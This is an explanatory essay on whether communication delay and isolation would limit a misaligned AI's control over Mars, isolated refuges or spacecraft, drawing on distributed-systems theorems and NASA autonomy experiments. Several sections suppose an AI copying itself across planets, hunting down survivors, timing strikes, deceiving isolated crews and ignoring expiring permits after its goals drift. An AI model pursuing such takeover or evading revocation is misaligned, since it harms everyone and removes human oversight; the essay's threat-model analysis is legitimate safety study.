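# Does physical distance and communication delay limit how far a misaligned AI's control could extend?

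## What it takes to control something far away

A misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. People who study the risks of advanced AI sometimes ask how far the power of such a system could extend. If it came to dominate the Earth, would it also dominate a settlement on Mars, an island with no working internet cable, or a ship bound for another star?

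Communication delay makes it hard to control distant machines directly, but many people who worry about AI doubt that distance would protect humans from it. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars and sometimes more than twenty. If an operator on Earth sees a Martian rover rolling towards a cliff and sends an order to stop, the order arrives long after the rover has gone over the edge. Running a whole planet of machines and people from Earth looks even harder, and Elon Musk has offered protection from AI as one reason to settle Mars. However, in an online debate over whether establishing a permanent off-Earth colony would reduce the risk of human extinction, Nathan Bouscal said he had heard no significant disagreement with the view that a colony would be more or less useless against AI, although it might help against almost every other danger. Another participant also thought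 a colony would be of little use.

Part of the trouble is that "control" covers several quite different abilities, and distance does not affect them all in the same way.

### Commanding, delegating and destroying

Real-time command means giving orders based on fresh reports from the place being controlled. One example is steering a camera drone by watching its video feed. If the picture freezes for five seconds, the drone may well hit a tree.

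Delegated control is control through a local agent that pursues the controller's goals without waiting for orders. For example, a landlord who lives abroad can pay a managing agent to find tenants and mend the boiler, and the flat still earns rent even if the two exchange letters only twice a year. This arrangement needs few messages, but it does need an agent who keeps serving the landlord's interests without supervision.

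Destructive reach is the ability to kill people or wreck things at a place, whether or not one can govern it. For example, anyone with a stone can break a neighbour's window, but that gives them no say in how the neighbour runs the household.

An AI might have one of these abilities over a place and lack the others. Arguments about Mars often fail to distinguish them. In *why a mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*, Landry argued that the cultures of Earth and Mars would eventually diverge and, as the title indicates, that this would lead to a dangerous military standoff. A commenter replied that present technology favours the defender, because an attacking fleet would be visible well before it arrived, though weapons moving at close to the speed of light might be unstoppable. That exchange is about destructive reach. Earth could lose every means of governing Mars and still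 be able to bombard it, so a failure of command would not by itself make the Martians safe.

### Slow links, thin links and broken links

Latency is the delay before a message arrives. No engineering can reduce it below the one-way light time, which is the time light takes to travel from sender to receiver. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 186,000 miles (300,000 kilometres) per second in a vacuum.

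Most of the figures in the table come from NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*. The figure for the far side of the Earth is based on the planet's circumference, which *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance* (Greenwood, 2026) gives as roughly 24,900 miles. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel half that distance. The right-hand column doubles each figure because a controller who asks a question has to wait for the signal to go out and the answer to come back.

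| Destination from Earth | One-way light time | Shortest wait for a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth, along the surface | about 67 milliseconds | about 0.13 seconds |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | about 3 to 22 minutes, depending on the planets' positions | about 6 to 44 minutes |
| Voyager 1, in late 2026 | about 24 hours | about 2 days |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 4.24 years | about 8.5 years |

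Light moves through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, and longer in practice because cables don't follow the shortest path. Sources disagree slightly about the delay to Mars. The IETF's *IP in Deep Space* (2026), a working draft from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, gives 4 to 24 minutes one way. NASA's upper figure is more consistent with the distance, since Earth and Mars are never much more than 400 million kilometres apart, which light covers in about 22 minutes.

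The same draft lists intermittent contact as a separate feature of deep-space communication. It is a different problem from delay because a slow link still delivers every message, while a link that comes and goes may deliver nothing for days. Engineers use the term network partition for a break that stops two parts of a network from exchanging messages while both keep running. Something like this happens regularly to Mars when the Sun comes between it and the Earth and blocks radio contact for nearly two weeks. Partitions can also happen over short distances. If the cable between two neighbouring buildings is unplugged, the computers in each can keep running but can't reach the other building, even though light travels between them too quickly for anyone to notice a delay.

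Bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, is separate from latency. A lorry full of hard drives has enormous bandwidth but a latency of hours, whereas an ordinary telephone call has little bandwidth and hardly any latency. The difference matters for an AI because controlling a distant machine in real time requires low latency, while the time needed to send a copy of itself there depends mostly on bandwidth. Suppose an AI's files fill one terabyte and a link to Mars carries ten megabits per second. The transfer takes a little over nine days, so the light delay of at most 22 minutes makes no practical difference. The same delay would prevent anyone from driving a rover by hand.

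Isolation, finally, describes people more than networks. An isolated group lacks physical traffic, data links or both with the rest of the world. If it lacks only one, a hostile AI could still try to reach it through the other. The winter crew of an Antarctic station may go months without a visitor but still have satellite internet, which the AI could use to try to deceive them. A village with no internet may still get a weekly delivery van, and the AI could send something in it.

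Voyager 1, a space probe that the United States launched in 1977, ran into two of these obstacles together in November 2026. On November 14, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026), the mission team became aware that the spacecraft was no longer sending science or engineering data. Foust (2026), in *Light-day journey*, reports that its carrier signal, the radio wave onto which a transmitter loads its data, was still arriving but had nothing encoded in it. Four days later, Voyager 1 became the first human-made object to pass one light-day from Earth, the distance at which a signal takes a day to travel each way. "It takes two days to diagnose anything," the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, said of the spacecraft.

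Dodd was still confident that the team would get the data back. The team had dealt with a similar fault in 2023, which it traced to an onboard computer. In the summer of 2026, it found a way to switch some devices off and others on to keep the propellant from freezing. This is a kind of control over a 1970s machine many billions of miles away, and it works because the faults did not need an immediate response.

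### The delay argument

The case for thinking that distance limits an AI's power usually stays informal. It is easier to examine as a list of premises:

1. To control a place, a controller must receive reports from it and return orders before the situation there has changed too much for the orders to be of use.
2. No message travels faster than light, so the shortest possible exchange of report and order takes longer the farther away the place is.
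3. At some distance, that exchange takes longer than the situation allows.
4. Therefore control ends at some distance.

The word "timely" often stands in for the condition in the opening premise, and it hides a number. Let T be the longest time that can pass between an event and the arrival of an order responding to it. A report and an order together cross the distance d twice. If c is the speed of light, and if the controller decides instantly, control requires that 2d/c be no greater than T, so the greatest distance at which it can work is:

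d = cT/2

For a task that needs a response within one second, the limit is about 150,000 kilometres, less than halfway to the Moon. If the task allows an hour, the limit is 30 light-minutes, which always includes Mars. Allowing two days also puts Voyager 1 within range. The formula therefore gives a different limit for each task, short for catching a falling object and very long for deciding where to build the next mine. Anyone arguing from delay that an AI on Earth could not rule Mars has to identify which tasks of ruling need an answer within minutes, and explain why nothing on Mars could perform them locally.

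Everyone in this debate accepts that the speed of light limits how fast messages can travel, but whether control requires timely messages is still open. Delegation is the obvious reason to doubt that it does. Spacecraft that handle emergencies on their own are relevant evidence, as are the trading companies that once governed distant ports by letters that spent months at sea. A narrower question is which kinds of work require separated computers to agree before any of them can act, and the design of a database shared between two planets gives a fairly exact answer.

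Delay could still limit a controller that delegates if its agents undergo goal drift, a gradual change in what an agent pursues, away from what it was first set to pursue. The controller needs reports to notice the drift and orders to correct it. The same formula applies, with T now standing for the time an agent takes to go badly astray. If T is an hour, delegation to Mars barely works. If it is ten years, the limit is five light-years, a little beyond Proxima Centauri. The limit therefore depends on how fast an AI's agents, or copies of the AI itself, would drift, and whether they would drift at all.

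### The refuge argument

People also reason from the other end, starting with those who might escape. A refuge is a place prepared or suited to keep a group of people alive through a global catastrophe, and the hope is that some refuge would hold out against an AI as it might against a pandemic. Spelled out, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. Some people are isolated from the rest of the world, or could become so.
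2. A misaligned AI cannot command isolated people, govern them through agents or destroy them.
3. Their isolation lasts for as long as the AI remains a danger.
4. They can survive and carry on without help from outside.

If all four hold, some people stay beyond the AI's power and humanity has a future through them.

Light-speed delay is not on this list, so the arguments from delay and isolation can succeed or fail separately. An island with no cable or satellite dish is only a few hundredths of a second from any computer on Earth at light speed, so only isolation could protect it. A Martian city with a busy radio link and regular cargo ships has a long delay but almost no isolation. Writers who recommend Mars as protection from AI tend to rely on both without saying which one would provide the protection.

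The premise about what an AI can do to isolated people has to hold for all three abilities at once. Cutting the data links affects command, but it is less clear that it affects a missile or an engineered disease, since neither needs access to the local network. The AI might also already be running on the refuge's own computers when the refuge is cut off. The evidence comes from plans for severing the internet and from work by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on whether an AI could reach every isolated community on Earth.

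A settlement is self-sufficient if it can survive indefinitely without supplies from outside. Self-sufficiency is hard to combine with isolation. Any shipments a young settlement needs to survive are also physical traffic, and a place remote enough to have no traffic is usually a hard place to grow food or make spare parts. The balance between the two differs among existing islands, existing shelters and a future Mars settlement.

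An AI might leave a small, distant group alone because destroying it wouldn't be worth the resources. That group would be less safe than one the AI couldn't reach, because the AI could later decide that destroying it was worthwhile.

### Power without a centre

The delay argument is appealing largely because people picture an AI ruler as one mind in one place, reading every report and issuing every order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a more general concept, the singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

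This definition doesn't require a central mind. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine, and he writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions. LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry in the online forum's reference pages, adds that a singleton need not micromanage its domain and that it might destroy a civilization when it comes to power.

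Bostrom stretched the idea of an agency even further. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values and everyone who held them would together count as one agency, and so as a singleton. His example was about civilizations, but it also applies to software. Copies of one AI on several planets, all with the same goals, could qualify even if they seldom communicated. However, their goals might drift apart, as discussed earlier.

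Bostrom wrote that the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart for anything one did to affect another. But a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach. By that standard, an AI that ruled everyone on Earth would not be a singleton while a self-governing Mars existed. If it wanted to remove every threat to its supremacy, it would have a reason to try to destroy the settlers or extend its own decision-making to Mars. To extend its decision-making, it would have to deal with a practical problem that engineers know well from ordinary computing, which is how to get machines that cannot communicate quickly to make decisions as one.

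## A database shared between Earth and Mars

Banks and airlines keep copies of the same records on several computers so that they don't lose the records if one machine fails. The copies have to agree, and computer scientists have proved results about how much communication that takes. The proofs cover any separated machines that exchange messages, including copies of an AI on different planets.

Suppose Earth and Mars share a ledger of who owns what. Five computers each hold a full copy, three on Earth (E1, E2 and E3) and two on Mars (M1 and M2). A message takes 20 minutes to travel between the planets. A change to the ledger becomes final, or "commits", once three of the five computers have stored it.

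Three matters because any two groups of three drawn from five computers share at least one member. If E1, E2 and E3 have stored "the water tank belongs to Ana", no three copies will all accept "the water tank belongs to Ben", because at least one of them already holds Ana's entry. Engineers call it consensus when separate computers agree on one value or one order of events despite delays and failures.

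### Forty minutes to buy a water tank

Ana, who lives on Earth, sends her purchase to E1, which stores it and forwards it to the other four copies. E2 and E3 store it and reply within a few milliseconds if they are near E1, or perhaps a fifth of a second if they are on other continents. E1 now has a majority and confirms the sale. M1 and M2 receive the purchase 20 minutes later, but Ana doesn't have to wait for them.

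Ben lives on Mars, and his purchase takes longer:

- **Minute 0:** Ben sends his request to M1. M1 and M2 store it almost at once, which makes two copies, one short of a majority.
- **Minute 20:** The request reaches Earth. E1 stores it, provided nobody has already bought the tank.
- **Minute 40:** E1's reply reaches M1, and Ben gets his confirmation or his refusal.

Faster computers on Mars wouldn't help Ben, because nearly all of his wait is travel time. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types: An Overview* (Preguiça, 2018) makes the same point about databases spread around the Earth, where the delay for one operation depends on the round-trip time between copies. Moving one copy from Earth to Mars would give Mars the majority and make Ana wait instead. No arrangement gives both planets quick commits, because each would need to hold more than half of the copies.

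Reading the ledger raises a similar problem. Ben can read M1 instantly, but its data about Earth is at least 20 minutes old. To be sure he hasn't missed a sale that finished before he asked, he has to query Earth and wait 40 minutes, and by then the answer is 20 minutes old.

### Why no cleverer design removes the wait

Sandberg and Lipton (1988), in *PRAM*, found a limit that applies to every design, and Attiya and Welch, in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability*, later restated it with exact assumptions about timing. Let W be the longest time a write can take, R the longest time a read can take, and d the one-way message delay. Then:

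W + R ≥ d

The assumptions are generous in that every computer has a perfect clock, every message arrives after exactly d, and local processing takes no time. The consistency requirement is also fairly weak, since the results only have to look as if all the reads and writes had happened one at a time, in some order that keeps each user's own actions in sequence.

The proof uses two records, X and Y, that both start at 0. Ana sets X to 1 and then reads Y. At the same moment, Ben sets Y to 1 and then reads X. If each of them finishes in under 20 minutes, no message can have crossed between the planets, so each reads 0, as they would have if the other had done nothing. In any single order of the four actions, Ana's read of Y must come before Ben's write to Y, because she read 0. Ben's write comes before his read of X, which must come before Ana's write to X, because he also read 0. Ana's write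 comes before her read of Y, so that read would have to come before itself, and no such order exists.

The bound for the two planets is therefore 20 minutes, not 40, and Attiya and Welch described methods that meet it exactly. In one of them, reads are instant. A writer sends the new value to everyone and waits 20 minutes, and then all the copies switch over together. The writer doesn't need a reply, because the message is certain to have arrived by then. Without perfect clocks, a write in their method with instant reads takes up to 2d, or 40 minutes. The five-copy ledger also takes 40 minutes, but that is because it has to survive lost messages and broken machines. M1 can't assume that an Earth copy has stored the entry, so it must wait for a reply.

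Attiya and Welch also studied queues, where users add items at one end and remove them from the other. Adding an item can be instant, but removing one takes at least d in the worst case. If removal were faster, computers on both planets could take out the same item before either heard from the other. Similarly, anyone can pay into a joint account without checking with the other planet, but a withdrawal is safe only if nobody else has just taken the same money.

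### Two weeks without a link

During solar conjunction, when the Sun blocks the link, most people on Earth wouldn't notice any difference in how the ledger works. E1, E2 and E3 still form a majority and keep committing changes in milliseconds. M1 and M2 can't reach a third copy, so they can't commit any changes on Mars.

The designers have to decide in advance what M1 should do with Ben's requests. If it refuses them until the link returns, the ledger stays correct but nobody on Mars can buy anything. If it accepts them, a buyer on Earth and a buyer on Mars might both buy the same tank, or each spend $80 million from a joint account that holds $100 million.

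The CAP theorem rules out a design that avoids both problems. The computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured it in 2000, and in 2002 Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved that no system can guarantee all three of these properties:

- **Consistency:** every operation appears to happen at a single instant, in one order for everyone, so a read that begins after a write has finished returns that value or a newer one.
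- **Availability:** every request to a working computer eventually gets a response.
- **Partition tolerance:** the other two guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

To prove it, suppose that the network loses every message between Earth and Mars. Ana writes a new value on Earth, and availability requires that her write finish. Later, Ben reads the same record on Mars, and availability requires that he get an answer. The Martian computers have received the same messages as they would have if Ana had done nothing, so they return the old value, which violates consistency. Clocks don't help, because the Martian computers can't use them to determine what Ana wrote.

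Lecture notes from the University of Washington call the theorem "usually misinterpreted" and much less general than its fame suggests. In particular, Gilbert and Lynch's definition of availability sets no deadline for a response, so the database counts as available even though Ben waits 40 minutes. Strictly, it would still count if he waited two weeks, as long as his radio kept resending the request until the Sun had moved out of the way. The theorem is about messages that never arrive, and on its own it puts no limit on what a controller can do over a slow link.

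Gilbert and Lynch also described a compromise for computers with clocks and a known limit on how long a message can take. A computer on Mars queries a central one on Earth and waits for a round trip plus processing time, a little over 40 minutes. If no answer comes, it treats the message as lost and returns the best value it has. In a refined version, the out-of-date answers stop within a fixed time after the link recovers. Their procedure requires that time to be longer than four waiting periods, or about two hours and 40 minutes for Mars. This would work well for a weather report, but it can't recover the $60 million the two planets have overspent.

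### Lost messages and silent machines

A link that loses only some of its messages causes a different problem, which computer scientists explain with a story about two generals. The generals are camped on opposite sides of a valley and will win only if both attack. Any messenger who crosses the valley may be captured. The generals want to exchange messages until each is certain the other will attack.

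The Two Generals problem has no solution if the generals must follow fixed rules, never attack alone, stay put when no messenger gets through, and both attack in at least one case. Suppose such rules existed. Among the cases in which both attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages. At least one message arrives in this case, because otherwise the generals would stay put. The sender of the last message to arrive hears nothing afterwards, so he would still attack if that message and everything sent after it were lost. The other general would then have to attack too, because neither attacks alone. Both would therefore attack with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts the assumption that the original case had the fewest.

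*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) lists the two generals problem among the "fearsome" negative results of its field, but the result only shows that the generals can't be certain of attacking together. If each message has a 10% chance of being lost, independently of the others, a general who sends ten copies of "attack at dawn" and then attacks will attack alone about once in ten billion tries. Delay doesn't matter here either, because on a link that is slow but never loses messages, one message that names a time far enough ahead is enough.

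*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves a limit that applies even when every message arrives. Several computers each start with a 0 or a 1 and must all settle on the same value. They have no clocks, a message may take any length of time, and at most one computer may stop working, without warning. Under these conditions, every fixed procedure that never gives conflicting answers has a possible run in which the computers never decide.

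Fischer and colleagues show that some starting point must leave both outcomes possible. Otherwise, two starting points that differ only in one computer's value would lead to different results. But if that computer stopped at once, the others couldn't tell the two apart, so they would reach the same result in both. From any point where both outcomes are possible, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, while keeping both possible. Repeating this delivers every message in turn and never produces a decision.

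This would also be true of five computers on one shelf, because the problem is that nobody can tell a dead machine from a slow one. The delay to Mars is long but fairly predictable from the planets' orbits, so if an answer from Earth was due after 40 minutes and hasn't arrived after an hour, something has probably broken. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result didn't mean such problems were unsolvable in practice. Designers of real databases set time limits for giving up on a machine and accept a small risk of stalling.

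### Work that needs no agreement

Sandberg and Lipton still proposed a shared memory design whose copies could become inconsistent, and they argued that standard programming techniques could avoid any ill effects. Later researchers worked out more generally which tasks can tolerate copies that disagree for a while.

Suppose the ledger also has a list of places where robots have found ice on Mars. During conjunction, computers on each planet add entries to their own copies of the list. When contact resumes, the computers combine the lists, and the result is the same regardless of which entries arrived first or whether some arrived twice.

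*Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) sets out general conditions for data that behaves like this. Any copy can accept a change without contacting the others. If the data meets those conditions, the copies are certain to end up the same, despite any number of failures.

A running total can work this way too. Suppose each computer counts only the tonnes of ore that its own robots have dug, and keeps the latest figure it has received for every other computer. E1 has "E1: 40, M1: 0" and M1 has "E1: 25, M1: 10". The counts never go down, so the larger number for each entry is the newer one. When the computers merge their records, they keep the larger numbers, which gives "E1: 40, M1: 10" and a total of 50.

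Ending up with the same data doesn't guarantee an acceptable result. If the computers tracked spending from the joint account this way, all five copies would eventually show that the two planets had spent $160 million out of $100 million.

Hellerstein and Alvaro describe the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), which separates tasks like the ice list from tasks like the joint account. A program is monotonic if new facts can add to its conclusions but never overturn one. According to the theorem, a program can run consistently on separate computers without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistently" here means that the final result doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive, which is a looser standard than the CAP theorem's.

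For example, one robot can immediately announce "there is ice in this crater", because no other report can make it false. "There is no ice anywhere on Mars" could be overturned by the next report, so no robot can safely announce it until every robot has finished. Hellerstein and Alvaro give examples from computer networks. One machine can detect that two programs are stuck waiting for each other as soon as it has the evidence, but it has to check with every other machine before deleting data as unused.

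They also observe that a program needs no coordination exactly when it can keep working through a partition. Monotonic tasks can therefore continue through the two weeks of conjunction. Other researchers have proved that these are also the tasks that require no list of the computers in the network. Copies of an AI that only gather and share findings therefore wouldn't need to know how many other copies there were.

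Hellerstein and Alvaro left the formal proof to others, and *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) gives a newer one. There is an exception when delays are predictable. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) reports that some non-monotonic tasks also need no coordination, as the paper defines it, if the computers work in synchronized rounds. A plausible reason is that a computer can then learn something from silence. If Earth's messages always take 20 minutes and never get lost, silence on Mars means that Earth had sent nothing as of 20 minutes ago, but it doesn't show what has happened since.

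Even tasks that fail the monotonicity test don't always require computers to communicate. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) considers decisions that permanently rule out an alternative, such as selling a tank to Ana and not to Ben. Two separated computers can conflict only if both are allowed to make the same decision. If each decision has a single owner, the owner can make it alone during a partition. In an election, for example, a vote is final, but each ballot belongs to one person, so ballots from two sides of a broken network never conflict.

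A better ledger would give the computers on Mars the final say over Martian property. Ben could then buy a Martian tank in milliseconds, even during conjunction. The operators would want a third computer on Mars, so that a majority there would still be working if one broke down. Only deals involving property on both planets would still have to wait for a reply.

### What separated copies of an AI could do

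These results show which work a misaligned AI with copies on both planets could continue during a communication blackout.

| Task | What the copies have to settle | During a two-week blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself onto new machines | Nothing, unless there is a limit on the total | Continues |
| Surveying land or looking for people | Nothing, because findings only add up | Continues, and the copies merge their maps later |
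| Gathering material | Who takes which sites, once, in advance | Continues |
| Spending from one shared budget | Each withdrawal | Stops on at least one planet, or risks overspending |
| Spending from a divided budget | The division, once, in advance | Continues until one planet's share runs out |
| Striking at a fixed time | The time, in advance | Goes ahead if the plan arrived before the blackout |
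| Striking once every copy is ready | Readiness, and then the order | Stops |
| Establishing that nobody is left to find | That every search has reported | Stops |

If the budget is divided so that Earth gets $60 million and Mars gets $40 million, Mars could run out while Earth still has money left. But the copies can't overspend the total, and they can adjust the shares whenever the link is working. Hellerstein and Alvaro point out that shops often take a looser approach, selling an item without checking the stock and apologizing if it has run out. An AI could do this with money it can repay, but not with rocket fuel, which it can't recover after burning it.

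If the copies have accurate clocks, they can arrange a strike on both planets with a message sent a week ahead to set the time. Changing the plan is harder. An order from Earth to call off the attack must leave at least 20 minutes before it begins, so neither planet can stop the other during the last 20 minutes. If the plan depends on Mars being ready, Mars's report takes 20 minutes to reach Earth and Earth's order takes another 20 to come back, by which time Mars may no longer be ready.

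The AI may not need precise timing, because the speed of light also limits how quickly its victims can warn each other. News of an attack on Earth couldn't reach people on Mars for 20 minutes, so an attack on Mars ten minutes after the one on Earth would still surprise them.

### How delay feels to a fast mind

An AI might think much faster than a person, which would make the same delay seem longer. At 1,000 times human speed, 20 minutes would feel like about 14 days, and a reply would seem to take nearly a month. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a mind running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain, which would watch a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet over several hours (passage reproduced in Milan, *On the potential of superfast minds*, 2024). For that mind, a message to Mars would seem to take about 139 days. At a million times human speed, which Bostrom also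 considers, it would seem to take 38 years.

A mind like that couldn't think as one across two planets, at least not at its full speed. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Anders Sandberg compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time its parts take to complete one step of processing, a ratio he puts between 0.1 and 10 for the human brain. The parts of a larger system can work together as closely only if they are slow enough for signals to keep up. Sandberg calculates that a computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, a little smaller than the Earth, could take about 25 such steps per second.

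The same reasoning gives a rough speed for a mind that spans Earth and Mars. Even at a ratio of 10, the top of Sandberg's range for the brain, each step would last two minutes, compared with about a hundredth of a second for a fast neuron. The combined mind would therefore run about 12,000 times slower than a human brain, and a thought that takes a person one second would take it more than three hours.

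However, Sandberg allows for larger systems made of smaller parts that are each synchronized internally and exchange messages more slowly. An AI could have a fast mind on each planet and settle joint plans over hours or days. The second mind would add little to some kinds of thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, points out that a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only slightly quicker than one. A second planet would help more with work that divides into separate jobs, such as surveying, than with a long chain of reasoning.

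Fast thinking doesn't shorten the distance at which control can work, either. The earlier limit, cT/2, depends on how soon events require a response. If a Martian city council takes a week to organize resistance, an AI on Earth has the same week to respond whether it thinks at human speed or a thousand times faster. Extra speed would even help, because the AI could do the equivalent of 19 years of planning in that week. The copy on Mars could also do the equivalent of four weeks of thinking in the 40 minutes before each reply, and might often work out Earth's answer before it arrived.

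### From "no single state" to "no control"

According to these theorems, copies of an AI on Earth and Mars can't share one record that is always up to date on both planets. This doesn't prove that the copies, or anyone else, couldn't control both planets at once.

The argument works only if governing requires such a record, and ordinary governments manage without one. A tax office never knows what everyone has earned so far today. It collects tax using last year's figures and corrects mistakes later. A singleton could put local owners in charge of taxes and territory on each planet. An AI whose copies all had the same goals could leave those decisions to whichever copy was nearest.

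The inference works better for decisions that the planets must make jointly and quickly. If the AI required Earth's approval for every large purchase on Mars, purchases would take at least 40 minutes and would stop during conjunction. The inference also works for withdrawing permission. Suppose a copy on Mars may run a factory unless Earth has revoked its authority. This rule is non-monotonic, because a new message can change whether the copy has permission. During a blackout, the copy can't know whether Earth has sent a revocation, and Earth can't make sure the copy stops.

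Earth could issue permits that expire. A 30-day permit would let a loyal copy keep working through the two weeks of conjunction, but a copy that went wrong just after a renewal could keep control of its factory for most of a month. One-day permits would limit the damage but shut every factory on Mars for most of conjunction. Both depend on the copy stopping when its permit runs out, which it might not do if its goals had changed.

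## Spacecraft that act without waiting for Earth

NASA engineers have worked for decades on a practical version of this problem: how to let a distant machine act alone while keeping the ability to correct it. Their basic method is to send the spacecraft a plan for the day or a list of goals. The craft carries out the plan, using its own sensors and software for anything that can't wait. Its report reaches Earth later, and the engineers use it to write the next plan.

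Spacecraft vary a lot in how much they decide for themselves. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999), a large team at the time usually wrote out every step of each activity in advance and in order. The experiment gave the spacecraft much more freedom.

### Software in charge of Deep Space 1

On May 17, 1999, NASA handed control of the space probe Deep Space 1 to an AI program named Remote Agent. The operators told it which goals to achieve in a given period, but not what to do at each moment, because they didn't know the exact conditions on board. The probe was about 120 million kilometres away, and a signal took around 13.5 minutes to make the round trip, according to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999).

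One part of the program picked the next goals from a long-term list, and another turned them into a schedule. A third broke each scheduled activity into commands, sent them and checked that they had worked. The last compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to infer what had failed, and recommended repairs.

Remote Agent's first plan worried the engineers because the program searched for it differently than it had in tests. They later found that the list of target asteroids on the spacecraft differed from the copy on Earth, so the program had correctly solved a slightly different problem from the one they thought they had given it.

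The engineers had also prepared a fake fault that made the camera seem stuck on when Remote Agent tried to switch it off. The program tried several more times and then, without help from Earth, wrote a new plan that allowed for the extra power the camera would use.

The next fault was real. At around 7 a.m. Pacific time on May 18, the engineers realized that Remote Agent hadn't switched off the ion engine when they expected it to. The spacecraft was in no danger, so they left the program as it was and sent several commands to find out more about its state. By late afternoon they had stopped the experiment and found the cause. Two processes in the part that carried out the plan were each waiting for a signal from the other. The code lacked a safeguard, so this could happen if one process got ahead of the other. The team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug,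 according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA centre that ran the mission.

The delay did little to slow the diagnosis, since the engineers had time for roughly 40 questions and answers between 7 a.m. and late afternoon. Shutting down the engine didn't depend on the stalled process, because Remote Agent had issued a backup shutdown command when it started the engine. Like the expiring permits for the Martian factory, that command could take effect without a new decision from anyone.

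The team quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers did not send it because they thought it needed more testing. They did accept a new six-hour set of goals, which the team had designed and tested overnight in about ten hours. Remote Agent ran it on May 21 with the bug still in place. It restarted an electronics unit that appeared to have failed, traced another problem to a sensor rather than the device it was measuring, and switched thrusters when one seemed stuck. Another real fault, in separate software, interrupted the start of the ion engine, but the experiment still met all its objectives.

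In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, Garret (2012) called the project a technological success but "a political disaster", and said that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what was technically possible in 1999 than of how NASA usually runs its missions.

### How much of the driving Perseverance does

The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, has a narrower kind of independence. People choose its route by studying images of the ground and marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. They then radio the route to Mars, as JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains. Between waypoints, a program called AutoNav can map the ground with the rover's cameras and steer around rocks. It also keeps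 the rover out of areas the planners have marked as forbidden.

With AutoNav steering, the rover averages about 93 metres an hour. In a 40-minute round trip to Earth, it would cover about 60 metres.

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the first 42.3 kilometres that Perseverance drove, up to December 11, 2025, and shows that the share driven autonomously depends on what counts as autonomous. The paper also uses the figure often given in news reports, more than 90% of the distance.

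| How the rover drove | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| It could steer around obstacles by itself | 31.9 km | 75% |
| It followed a path from Earth but would stop for an obstacle | 0.3 km | 0.6% |
| It followed a path from Earth and ignored its own analysis of the ground | 9.9 km | 23% |

The higher figure probably includes stretches where the software examined the ground but the rover followed the path sent from Earth. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) similarly wrote that the rover had used AutoNav "to evaluate" 88% of its first 17.7 kilometres. The longest distance it had driven without human review was 699.9 metres.

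Either share is much larger than earlier rovers managed. The twin rovers Spirit and Opportunity used their version of AutoNav for only about 5% of their driving, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). Perseverance passed Opportunity's distance record on October 11, 2026, after five and a half years on Mars, whereas Opportunity took almost 15 years to cover the same distance.

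AutoNav still needs human help on difficult ground. Perseverance couldn't use it for two months in the spring of 2024 because the slopes were steeper than the 16 degrees its settings allowed or there were too many rocks. Later that year the rover repeatedly halted on a slippery hill, and then on ground so featureless that the software couldn't measure the rover's progress. In response, engineers turned off the usual fault protection for one drive and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres.

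The engineers also changed AutoNav itself, and the rover began using the new version in August 2025. Transmission time was a trivial part of the wait for the new version. The engineers test new driving software on a duplicate rover on Earth, but they had removed some of its wheel motors for another experiment, so they had to leave some new features switched off on Mars until they could finish the tests.

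Perseverance also depends on people to send it plans. When wildfires closed JPL in January 2025, the team suspended operations for twelve days. The following winter, the rover stayed parked for about a month around solar conjunction, as IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars* reported.

The engineers are trying to make each plan last longer. In February 2026, the rover worked out its own position by comparing its pictures with an orbital map the engineers had sent. Knowing its position more accurately should let it drive a kilometre or more on a single plan. The processor it used has faulty memory, so the software accepts a position only when two runs closely agree.

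### An AI model plans the route

On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance made the first AI-planned drives on another world. It covered 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. JPL's engineers had Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, plan the drives and gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover.

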